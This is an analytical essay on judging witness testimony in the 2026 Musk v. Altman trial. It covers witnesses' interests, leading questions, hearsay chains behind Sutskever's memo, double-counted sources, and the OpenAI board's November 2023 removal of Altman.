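PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports that OpenAI argued Musk had sued to bolster xAI, the competitor he launched in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers also tried to put one of his text messages into evidence. Two days before the trial, Brockman had suggested that both sides drop their claims, and Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". Gonzalez Rogers excluded the message because OpenAI should have offered it while Musk was testifying, according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Since she excluded it because of timing, a reader can still weigh it as a sign of bias.

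Musk's lawyers could also point to financial interests among OpenAI's witnesses. Altman holds stakes in several companies that do business with OpenAI, including the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). He also admitted to an indirect stake in OpenAI through the startup incubator Y Combinator (Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*). Molo confronted Brockman with a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman had asked himself what would take him to $1 billion (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)). A Musk victory could also have derailed OpenAI's planned public share offering (ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026)), so anyone who held shares had a reason to want him to lose.

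Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, had the closest personal tie to Musk. She has four children with him and had worked at three of his companies, according to Local News Matters (2026). *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) adds that she had been a party to the suit against OpenAI before dropping her claims.

| Witness | Interest | Which way it pushes | What would count against it |
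|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Plaintiff; founded the rival xAI | Towards a dishonest Altman and a stolen charity | Admitting that he knew of, or backed, a for-profit arm |
| Altman | His job, board seat and reputation; an indirect stake in OpenAI; stakes in companies it deals with | Towards having been candid with the board | Admitting that he misled directors or kept things from them |
| Brockman | Defendant; a stake of almost $30 billion; lost the board chair in November 2023 | Towards defending Altman and faulting the old board | Admitting that the board had good grounds |
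| Sutskever | OpenAI shares that had risen in value, by an amount his lawyer told him not to reveal; legal fees that OpenAI was probably paying; his own AI company; his vote to dismiss Altman and later reversal | Shares and fees towards protecting OpenAI; the vote towards justifying the dismissal; the reversal towards criticising it | Depends on which interest the answer touches |
| Murati | Founded a rival, Thinking Machines Lab; supplied material for the case against Altman | Towards criticising Altman and playing down her own part | Defending Altman, or admitting a larger part in his removal |
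| Toner and McCauley | Their own decision was under attack, and they lost their seats after it | Towards showing that they had good grounds and took care | Admitting that they checked too little |
| Zilis | Children and a home with Musk; work for his companies; a former plaintiff | Towards Musk | Contradicting his account of what the founders promised |
| Nadella | Runs Microsoft, a defendant and major investor | Towards playing down Microsoft's influence | Admitting pressure on the board |
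| Bret Taylor and Zico Kolter | Current OpenAI directors; Taylor chairs the board and helped commission the WilmerHale review | Towards defending Altman's return and the present board | Criticising either |

A statement in the last column deserves extra weight because a witness with a reason to slant an answer one way has little reason to invent the opposite. Zilis conceded under questioning that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, which is some of her most useful testimony because it hurt the man she lives with. Toner criticized the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft created to review potentially risky models before release, but she also said that its procedures had become "less slapdash" over time. That concession is smaller, but it makes her harder to dismiss as someone who would say anything against the company.

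Sutskever's testimony is harder to judge. He testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. He had cast one of the four votes, so he was criticising himself. But the answer also suited OpenAI, in which he held shares and which he thought was probably paying his lawyers. His confirmation that he had believed Altman to be a liar hurt OpenAI but helped justify his own vote. Because each answer partly served his interests, neither should be given the full weight of a statement against interest.

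Some concessions do the witness no harm. When Altman agreed that he had heard people call him deceptive, the jurors had already heard several of those people say so.

### Whose words are in the answer

News reports often quote testimony without the question, which hides how much of the wording came from a lawyer. Molo read Sutskever the memo's opening charge, that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", and asked whether that was clearly his view at the time. Sutskever said, "Correct." He gave the same answer when asked whether he had told the independent directors so beforehand, and when asked whether they had expressed concern. These are leading questions, which contain the answer the lawyer wants. Sutskever's answers show that he agreed, but they show little about how he would have described the events himself. When Molo then asked an open question, what action he had thought appropriate,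 Sutskever supplied the word "termination" himself.

A careful witness can reject the wording of a question. When Eddy asked Sutskever how long he had been planning to propose Altman's removal, Sutskever objected to the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible. He said he had been considering it for at least a year. A report that he had planned it for a year would attribute the lawyer's word to him.

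His own lawyer influenced the answers too. Agnolucci's usual objection, "object to form", means that a question is badly put. The witness normally still answers, and a judge can rule on the objection later. Federal rules require lawyers to object without suggesting an answer, but it can be hard to tell an objection from a hint. When Eddy asked what Sutskever thought of the process that led to the removal, Agnolucci called the question vague and speculative, and Sutskever asked Eddy to elaborate. When Molo asked who was paying his legal fees, Agnolucci interjected "if he knows", and Sutskever said he wasn't sure. A few questions later he thought it was probably OpenAI. Both first responses may have been honest, but a reader who skips the objections won't notice that his lawyer spoke before each one.

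Time pressure also mattered, because federal rules normally limit a deposition to seven hours. Agnolucci invoked that limit when Eddy asked whether Sutskever had viewed Toner and McCauley as experts in AI safety. Eddy kept promising that she had little left. She covered a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival AI company, in less than two pages of transcript, and stopped at 7:14 in the evening. In Molo's last round, the lawyers talked over one another so much that the court reporter stopped transcribing and called a break. Short answers late in the deposition may reflect fatigue or lack of time rather than having nothing more to say.

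The highlighted exhibits that Eddy complained about were another influence. Highlighting draws a witness's attention to one sentence and away from whatever qualifies it. OpenAI's lawyers had received clean copies, so they could not see during the questioning which passages Musk's team had highlighted for the witness.

Lawyers also ask questions to plant an idea. Eddy asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with the funder Open Philanthropy, then about that organisation's link to Holden Karnofsky, and then about Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Together the questions suggest that Toner favoured a competitor, but Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of the first link, and his answers don't come close to proving it. Eddy's omissions also fit the interests of her client, OpenAI. After Sutskever called the process rushed she asked why, but in the published pages she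 never asked whether the directors had been right about Altman. That question might have drawn a helpful "no", but it risked a "yes" that would have badly hurt OpenAI.

At trial, lawyers and witnesses were also addressing the jurors. Molo began his cross-examination of Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. That exchange was meant for the jurors, and a reader learns nothing about the board from it. Witnesses also prepare their testimony with jurors in mind. Wang reports that one of Musk's lawyers asked Brockman how many times he had rehearsed his explanation that his journal entries expressed frustration and not a plan.

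### What hostile questions find

A relaxed interview would probably produce more natural answers than cross-examination, but an interviewer depends on the guest's goodwill, seldom has the guest's private messages and can't insist on an answer. When Eddy cross-examined Zilis on 6 May 2026, she had Zilis's emails and texts and the transcript of her deposition. She repeatedly used the transcript to point out answers that had changed.

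One change in Zilis's testimony concerned a February 2018 text, sent as Musk was leaving OpenAI's board, in which she asked him whether to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing. Musk told her to do so and added that he would try to move three or four people to Tesla. At trial, Zilis said that the founders were going through a "weird half breakup" and that she had only been trying to find out where Musk stood. *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026) reports that she had not remembered that context at her deposition. Eddy remarked that her "long-lost memories" had come back, but the judge sustained an objection, and a lawyer's remarks are not evidence.

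At trial, Zilis also no longer remembered a phone call she had described at her deposition. She had testified that she left the board after Altman called to say he had heard that Musk was starting a competitor, and that she told him it was time to resign if that was true. Eddy had a text in which Zilis told a friend that she had to resign because Musk's effort had "become well-known".

Lopatto thought the changes in Zilis's account suited Musk's case and did not believe her. But Lopatto's report is openly opinionated, and the changes may be innocent. People forget phone calls, and a witness who rereads old messages before a trial may recover some of the context. The deposition is still the better evidence on the resignation, because Zilis gave that account earlier and in more detail, and it fits the text to her friend. Her later explanation of the 2018 message adds little to what she wrote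 at the time. Her manner would have been a poor guide to any of this, since even Lopatto thought she handled cross-examination better than any witness up to that point, and Local News Matters described her as composed throughout.

Hostile questioning can also make testimony worse. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Atty Of Tricking Jury In Fiery Cross* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Musk spent much of his cross-examination accusing OpenAI's lawyer of trying to "trick" him and the jurors. In the Watergate hearings, Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean to say exactly what Nixon had told him on 15 September. Dean hedged at first and admitted he could not recall one of the phrases, but as Baker kept pushing, he began to vouch for exact wording. He insisted he had told Nixon the matter had been "contained", a word that does not appear in the transcript. Neisser thought the exchange may have made Dean more credible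 to those watching. When a witness becomes more precise under pressure, the new detail needs support from a document or someone else who was there.

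## Tracing claims to their source in the Sutskever deposition and memo

Murati was Sutskever's source for most of the accusations in his memo that lawyers have discussed in public. She had taken part in some of the events, but she had heard at least one story from a colleague. Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked Sutskever for the source of one claim after another. Less than a tenth of the transcript is public, but the public part includes his answers, which let a reader trace several claims back through the people who passed them on.

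### How the memo came about

Sutskever discussed his complaints with the independent directors before he wrote them down. After some of these conversations, they asked him for supporting screenshots, and he responded with the 52-page memo. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request, but said all three directors might have made it together.

He gave the same account of its origin at trial, where he testified that he had prepared the document at the board's request. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) opens with the statement that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, which suggests that he began in late 2022. Later in the story, however, he confirms only that he had been thinking about acting against Altman for at least a year, as he also said in his deposition. This does not establish when he started collecting evidence,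 which readers would need to check in the trial transcript.

Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner because he was discussing the matter only with them. He kept it from Altman because he felt that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear." He used a disappearing email to guard against a leak, and when Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked what exactly he feared, he called it a generalized concern. He probably showed the memo to Murati before sending it, though he didn't definitely remember doing so, and he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI. So no colleague with a different view of Altman had a chance to correct it before the directors saw it.

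On the first page of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought Altman should be dismissed, so the memo was an argument for that. He said he had been "pretty careful" with it and had included the screenshots to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence. This can be a good way to show a pattern of behaviour, since no single incident has to be conclusive, but it works much less well if most of the evidence comes from one person.

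### What the directors heard and what was true

A statement made outside court is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that its content is true, and a judge will exclude it unless an exception applies. It isn't hearsay if the lawyer offers it only to show that somebody heard it and may have acted on it. The same distinction is useful outside a courtroom. Sutskever's claim that Y Combinator pushed Altman out is very good evidence of what three OpenAI directors had been told about Altman by November 2023, but poor evidence of what happened at Y Combinator.

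Sutskever can speak first-hand about the conversations, the request for screenshots and the sending of the memo, so his deposition is strong evidence that the directors received these accusations and wanted supporting evidence. It is weak evidence of what they did next, because he could not say whether they had followed up on his suggestions and did not recall any discussion with them about speaking to the people he had named. The directors may have made inquiries without telling him.

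Toner's trial testimony fills part of this gap. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, reports her testimony that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, and that Murati's conversations with the directors were a significant factor in the decision. The directors could therefore question Murati themselves, which is better than relying only on Sutskever's memo for her claims. They still relied on Murati as the witness to some of the events.

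They may have asked for screenshots because they were unwilling to act on a colleague's word, which would count in their favour. They may also have been close to a decision already and wanted documents to support it. Sutskever remembers too little about the request to establish their motive.

### The chain behind each claim

The table covers the main claims that Eddy raised with Sutskever.

| Claim in the memo | How it reached Sutskever | What he said about checking it |
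|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Brad Lightcap told Murati, and Murati told Sutskever | He did not ask Lightcap |
| Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati told him; her own source is unknown | He did not ask Brockman |
| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about safety review | Murati supplied the screenshots | He did not speak to Kwon |
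| Altman set Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, against Murati | Murati told him | Eddy did not ask |
| Altman would neither accept nor reject Dario Amodei's wish to run all research and have Brockman fired | Eddy did not ask; the memo lists Sutskever as a party to the conflict | He said he lacked precise knowledge of Amodei's conditions |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | Murati supplied her written review of Altman | He did not speak to Diane Yoon, whom the memo places at meetings between the two |
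| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run | He heard Altman's statements to him; how he learned of the statements to Pachocki is unclear | Eddy did not ask |

Eddy asked about the origin of six items, and Sutskever attributed every one to Murati. The items were the claims about Y Combinator, Stripe, safety review and Daniela Amodei, plus Murati's review of Altman and a screenshot of texts between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever first said he did not remember how he got those texts, and named Murati only after Eddy suggested her. The six items are not a fair sample of the 52-page document, because Eddy chose them and it helped OpenAI to portray the memo as hearsay from one unhappy executive. Sutskever's earlier answer to Molo is better evidence, because Molo represented the side that wanted the memo to look credible,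 and Sutskever volunteered that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati.

The Y Combinator claim has the longest chain of sources. It passed through Lightcap, Murati and Sutskever before it reached the directors, and Lightcap may have heard it from somebody else. Sutskever did not hide Lightcap's part, and Eddy learned of it from the document in front of her. The directors could have seen it there too and asked Lightcap about the claim.

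Sutskever's strongest claim is that Altman told him and Pachocki conflicting things, since he knows first-hand what Altman told him. But he would have first-hand knowledge of what Altman told Pachocki only if he was present or saw the messages. Conflicting statements also don't prove lying. An executive who tells two colleagues different things may be deceiving one of them, may have changed his mind, or may be putting off an argument. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had perceived the conflict as lying. Sutskever's lawyer, Agnolucci, objected and threatened to end the questioning, and Sutskever never answered.

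Murati described the same habit. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her sworn statement that her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Because she and Sutskever were each describing their own dealings with Altman, this is the best-supported part of the memo's general charge. However, Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to Reuters, and people who have discussed a colleague's failings for months tend to interpret new incidents in the same way.

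Murati had also put complaints in writing earlier. Field describes a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, in which Murati objected to constant panic, sudden changes of priority and learning of his concerns from other people. She wrote that he often told her that some person or area was failing, but also that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong, which seemed to her to conflict. This may or may not be the review that Sutskever copied into his memo, but it is good evidence that she held these views 14 months before the dismissal and did not invent them to justify it. The passages that Field quotes support the charges of chaos and undermining much better than the charge of lying, because it is not dishonest for a manager to admit that he might be wrong, though it may be confusing.

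### What Sutskever did not check

Sutskever agreed that he had not spoken to Lightcap, Brockman, Kwon or Yoon about the events he said involved them. He also knew of no board member who had talked to Peter Welinder, another executive he had listed as a witness. When Eddy asked why he had not approached any of these people, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

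Sutskever had an obvious practical reason not to ask Brockman about Stripe or Kwon about Altman's honesty. Altman could have heard about the question within the hour, and Sutskever was anxious to prevent that. But he did not give this as his reason, so readers should not assume it was.

In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors might want to talk to certain people, including two OpenAI researchers, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had done so, and the public record does not show whether anyone did. If nobody did, the directors who received the suggestions are at least as much at fault as Sutskever.

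Eddy also asked whether it had been a mistake to rely on second-hand knowledge. Sutskever answered that such knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation", and that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He conceded that he had known less than he thought, but not that the claims were false. Just before, Eddy had asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. At trial seven months later, he again confirmed that Altman had undermined executives and pitted them against each other, and he called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", as Reuters reported.

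### GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board

A first-hand witness has since testified about one of the memo's claims. The claim concerns whether GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, had to go to the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) for review before release.

Sutskever's section on the episode is headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". All of its screenshots came from Murati. At his deposition, he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, he said he had thought at the time that he knew, "through secondhand knowledge", but now realized he hadn't. He was also unsure of Kwon's job title at the time.

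Murati gave her version in a video deposition shown to the jurors. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that, according to her testimony, Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said, "No." After speaking with Altman, she had gone to Kwon and found that the two men's accounts did not match. To be safe, she made sure the DSB reviewed the model. Peters does not name the model, but the details fit the GPT-4 Turbo episode in the memo.

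Murati knows first-hand what Altman and Kwon each told her. If her memory is right, the two accounts differed, and Altman's statement about the legal department was probably wrong. She does not know first-hand what Kwon, or any other lawyer, had said to Altman. Altman could have misread a vague answer from Kwon, or Kwon could have changed his mind between the two conversations. Calling Altman's statement a lie, as Sutskever did in his heading, requires knowing that Altman knew it was false, and only Altman, Kwon and any messages between them could establish that. The questioning lawyer allowed for this by asking only for Murati's understanding.

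Kwon's account is publicly known only through Murati. He joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now its chief strategy officer, so he would have a reason to protect Altman if he testified. If he confirmed Murati's story despite that, his testimony would be strong evidence for it.

Altman's known reply to the charge of dishonesty is general. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told Molo under cross-examination, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). If he gave a specific answer about GPT-4 Turbo, it would be in the trial transcript or in the unpublished parts of his deposition. OpenAI's side came closest to a specific answer in Eddy's questions to Sutskever. She asked whether he knew that Kwon had "in fact" been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, and whether he knew which side Altman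 had taken on the review. Eddy may have had documents that contradicted Sutskever's account, or may just have wanted him to admit that he didn't know, but her questions are not evidence of either.

In her deposition, McCauley agreed that Altman's alleged misstatement about the legal department was among the incidents behind his dismissal. The lawyer described the incident, and she added only that "we saw screenshots to that effect", as Heath quotes her. Her testimony shows that the claim reached the board and mattered to at least one director, but it is not independent evidence of what Altman told Murati.

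Even if Murati is right in every detail, the episode does not fit the board's public explanation well. The directors announced that Altman had not been candid with them, but here he allegedly misled an executive, and the DSB reviewed the model anyway. The directors could reasonably have worried that a chief executive who misreports a legal opinion to his chief technology officer would do the same to them, but that is an inference from his treatment of Murati, and the published charge has to be supported by evidence of his own dealings with the directors.

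### When three reports are really one

The GPT-4 Turbo claim has only one witness, but readers may think it has three because it appears in Sutskever's memo, McCauley's deposition and Murati's deposition.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, as likely to be true as false. Someone then reports that it is true, and such a report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the report triples the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Each further report triples the odds again only if the person making it learned of the event independently. The numbers below illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates about Altman.

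| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three independent reports | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 to 1 | About 96% |
| Three reports that repeat one source | 3 × 1 × 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three reports that partly overlap | 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 6.75 to 1 | About 87% |

The claim has about a one in 28 chance of being false in the 96 percent case, but a one in four chance if the three reports repeat one source. Murati's oath helps because it gives her a reason to be careful that she did not have when she sent screenshots to Sutskever. A reader might decide that her sworn report deserves 5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, which gives 83 percent. The reader should then apply the 5 to 1 once and not count the memo as additional evidence.

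A story also becomes weaker evidence each time someone passes it along. Suppose the original source would make the report 60 percent of the time if the claim were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false, which is the same 3 to 1. If a go-between reverses the message one time in five, the odds fall to 1.75 to 1, or 64 percent. A second equally unreliable go-between lowers them to about 1.37 to 1, or 58 percent. The earliest known source of the Y Combinator story was Lightcap, and it then passed through Murati and Sutskever. They may well have been much more accurate than this, but the loss at each step is why historians and courts prefer to hear from the original source.

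In the public argument about Altman's honesty, it is easy to count the same source twice. Peters notes that Toner said in a 2024 podcast that executives had given the board evidence of Altman lying and being manipulative. Those executives presumably included Murati and Sutskever, so the podcast does not corroborate the memo. At trial, Molo told Altman that seven former OpenAI officials had said he was not trustworthy, according to the German broadcaster DW. Seven accounts would be strong evidence if each described separate dealings with Altman. Axios lists Murati, Sutskever and Toner among the former insiders whose testimony Musk's lawyers used, and the accounts of the first two overlap. Toner and McCauley had also dealt with Altman directly as directors, so their evidence does not just repeat Murati's. It is therefore better to sort the testimony by incident and count the people who saw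 each one.

Qualifications can also be lost as a claim is repeated. While questioning Altman on the stand, Molo cited testimony from a former board member about a "toxic culture of lying" at OpenAI. The source is probably McCauley, who described a culture of lying in her deposition. But in the passage that Heath quotes, she prefaced the remark with "as was being reported to me". She was passing on what employees had told her about one another. That qualification was missing when Molo put the phrase to Altman and when DW reported it.

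Journalism has the same problem when its sources are anonymous. Keach Hagey's long account of the dismissal, published in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025, became Exhibit 20 at Sutskever's deposition. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi called it by far the best-researched account of the events and wrote that anonymous sources had confirmed his own earlier version. Both accounts may be right, but an outsider cannot tell whether the people who spoke to Hagey or to the blogger were the people behind the memo, and so cannot count the article, the blog and the memo as three separate confirmations. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had.

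Readers can check such an article against sworn testimony, sentence by sentence. Eddy read Sutskever two statements from Hagey's article. Sutskever confirmed the first, that he had been waiting until the board's make-up would allow Altman's removal. The second said he had expected employees to cheer, and he corrected it, saying he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. Hagey's sources evidently knew more about his plans than about his expectations.

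The best defence of the memo is that it included screenshots, so the directors did not have to take Murati's word for everything. A screenshot of a message from Altman is a contemporaneous document and is evidence in its own right. If Altman wrote to Murati that the lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review, and Kwon wrote to her that they had not, then the directors could see the discrepancy for themselves, and Murati's memory and her opinion of Altman would hardly matter. Messages from two different people can count as two pieces of evidence even if one person collected them. On this view, Sutskever's failure to interview Kwon was a much smaller lapse than it sounds, because he already had Kwon's position in writing.

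The defence is sound as far as the screenshots go, but it depends on their contents, which are mostly not public. A screenshot of Altman's own message is evidence of what Altman wrote. A screenshot in which Murati tells Sutskever what Lightcap told her is evidence only that she told him so, and it remains second-hand when printed in a memo. McCauley's phrase "to that effect" could cover either kind. The person who takes a screenshot also chooses where it starts and stops, and Murati chose which conversations to pass on. An omitted message, such as a later correction from Altman or an earlier, vaguer answer from Kwon, could change the meaning of the exchange even if every screenshot is genuine.

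To check this, a reader would need the page of Exhibit 19 that Eddy cited for the episode (production number ending in 531) and the full message threads from Altman's or Kwon's own files. Testimony from Kwon about what he told Altman would add evidence that screenshots from Murati's phone could not provide.

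## What the witnesses say about Altman's removal and return

Toner, McCauley, Sutskever, Murati, Altman, Nadella and Zilis have all testified about OpenAI's November 2023 crisis or the events that led to it. They mostly agree on what happened but disagree on whether the directors were right. In the table, "agreed" means the witnesses who addressed a point gave compatible accounts, and "one witness" means only one person's published testimony covers it.

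| Point | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever considered removing Altman for about a year | One witness | Sutskever, twice under oath |
| The directors' discussions began when Sutskever approached them | One witness | Toner; Sutskever's published answers are consistent with hers |
| The directors had no notice of ChatGPT's launch | Agreed | Toner, McCauley and Zilis; Altman largely concedes it |
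| Altman was dishonest with the directors | Disputed | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever against Altman |
| The directors voted without hearing Altman's side | One witness | Toner, against her own interest |
| Toner told executives that OpenAI's destruction could fit its mission | One witness | Sutskever; a letter from the time supports him |
| The board discussed a merger with Anthropic | Agreed | Sutskever and Toner |
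| The directors gave no real explanation for the dismissal | Disputed | Nadella and Altman; one of Murati's texts points the other way |
| Microsoft could veto new directors | Disputed | Musk's lawyers against Nadella; the texts survive |

### How removal became possible

Bloomberg Government reports that Sutskever told the jurors, as he had said in his deposition, that he had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. His doubts therefore date to mid-November 2022 or earlier, probably before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. He did nothing at first because he needed a board on which the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, though he could not remember who they were.

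Changes in the board's membership support his account. Zilis, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and former congressman Will Hurd all left in 2023, and the board shrank from nine members to six. A majority of nine is five, so the four directors who removed Altman would have been one vote short on the old board.

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the decision started with Sutskever, who confided his concerns. At Sutskever's deposition, Eddy referred to a conversation with Toner about Altman's management that Sutskever had described earlier, in pages that are missing. Sutskever also said that he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023.

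Weeks before he voted with Toner to remove Altman, he had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. She had published an article in October 2023 that he remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to have written it.

### The reasons each witness gave

Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal. The directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" among themselves, and she said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. Summaries of the testimony can misstate this. Field and Lopatto (2026) contributed to a live trial log, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, in which one entry gives the primary reason as Altman's lack of candour about his interest in an OpenAI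 startup fund. The fund was among the directors' complaints, but ranking it first contradicts Toner's testimony.

McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. Her answers were similar to Toner's, which is good evidence that the directors had an agreed position. But the two had deliberated together, so their answers aren't independent findings about Altman.

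McCauley also accepted six specific incidents as factors. A lawyer listed them and she agreed to each in turn, so the wording and selection were his or hers and not McCauley's. According to the extract that Heath published, they were:

- Altman's slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board
- his statement that OpenAI's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without a safety review
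- his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release
- his claim that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board
- his account of the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo

Four of the six concern safety reviews or safety expertise, which the board did not mention in its public announcement. McCauley did not rank the six, and about the first she said only that the failure to add independent directors had "exacerbated our concerns".

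The claim about Toner leaving the board deserves more attention than it usually gets. Field and Lopatto record testimony that Altman told Sutskever another director had suggested Toner should resign, and that the director denied saying so. That director was McCauley, according to her deposition. She knows first-hand what she said, as Sutskever does what Altman told him. Altman's alleged falsehood was also told to a fellow director and concerned who should be on the board, so it fits the public charge that he was not candid with the board much better than the GPT-4 Turbo episode does.

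The weak point is Sutskever's memory, because in the published pages he recalls discussing Toner's position with Altman but not the specifics. Altman could also have taken a vaguer remark by McCauley as support for Toner's departure. Messages from October 2023 between Altman and Sutskever, or between Altman and McCauley, would be the best way to find out. Brockman testified that he supported removing Toner but did not specify a reason, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*.

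In her most quoted testimony, McCauley went beyond the board's dealings with Altman and said that people at OpenAI were copying his behaviour, which had produced "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit". Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, also attributes the phrase in the headline to her, which confirms that Molo got it from her. Her evidence about the culture was mostly second-hand. Her statement that the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what the chief executive told them is stronger evidence, because it describes her own state of mind.

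Murati, who had no vote, described her complaints more narrowly. She stood by her criticisms of Altman but called them "completely management related", Field reports. She had wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her ability to do her job. But she also testified that he was sometimes deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times. A director could reasonably have treated those complaints as evidence about Altman's honesty, but Murati does not appear to have been asking for him to be fired.

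Altman disagreed with the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. His cross-examination produced little detail about this because Molo spent more than ten minutes on a list of people who had called Altman a liar, until Gonzalez Rogers wanted to move on, Lopatto reported from the courtroom. Altman has given a more specific answer about ChatGPT.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner and McCauley both testified that they had no advance notice of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and learned of it from screenshots on social media, according to the technology news site GeekWire. McCauley found it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.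 She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026).

Zilis was also a director at the time. Robertson and her colleagues quote her testimony that "the entire board had voiced extreme concern" over the lack of communication. She can't have meant that literally, since Altman and Brockman were on the board. She said the lack of communication was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. Her ties to Musk gave her a reason to criticise Altman, but she left the board months before the dismissal, so she had no need to justify it.

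Altman has replied that the release was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about this release. Because he had reason to deny this, his admission is strong evidence that they had no notice.

Whether Altman should have told the directors remains in dispute. Toner's deposition gives him some support, because she said the board had seen a demonstration of GPT-4, a more capable model than the one behind ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022. The directors therefore knew what the technology could do. OpenAI also did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. But a board responsible for a safety mission might reasonably want to know when the public is about to get access to a model, even one its members have seen. Minutes or agendas from the autumn of 2022 could show whether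 Altman is right about the months of discussion.

The directors kept Altman in his job for almost a year after the launch. The episode probably mattered to them in November 2023 because it was consistent with later ones.

### The vote

Field reports that on 16 November Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo signed the document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Accounts of the dismissal usually date it to the 17th, when the board announced it. The board told Murati on the night of the 16th. She called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon on the 17th, and OpenAI published the announcement immediately afterwards.

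Toner conceded much of what OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show about how the board had prepared. The directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, had not looked at either man's personnel file, and had not consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers. She had an interest in playing down these facts, which fit Sutskever's description of a rushed process. Murati testified that the board had not followed a process that could be trusted.

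The witnesses disagree about whether the directors had good reasons for acting without warning. Sutskever believed that Altman would make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. That is a reason not to warn Altman, but a weaker reason to have no plan for explaining the decision once it was public. Nadella testified that someone on the board should have called him beforehand, and that the whole affair was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. His company had billions of dollars at stake, while the directors owed their duty to the charity's mission. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers, and the directors had not found out what Microsoft would do if they removed Altman.

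### D'Angelo's missing account

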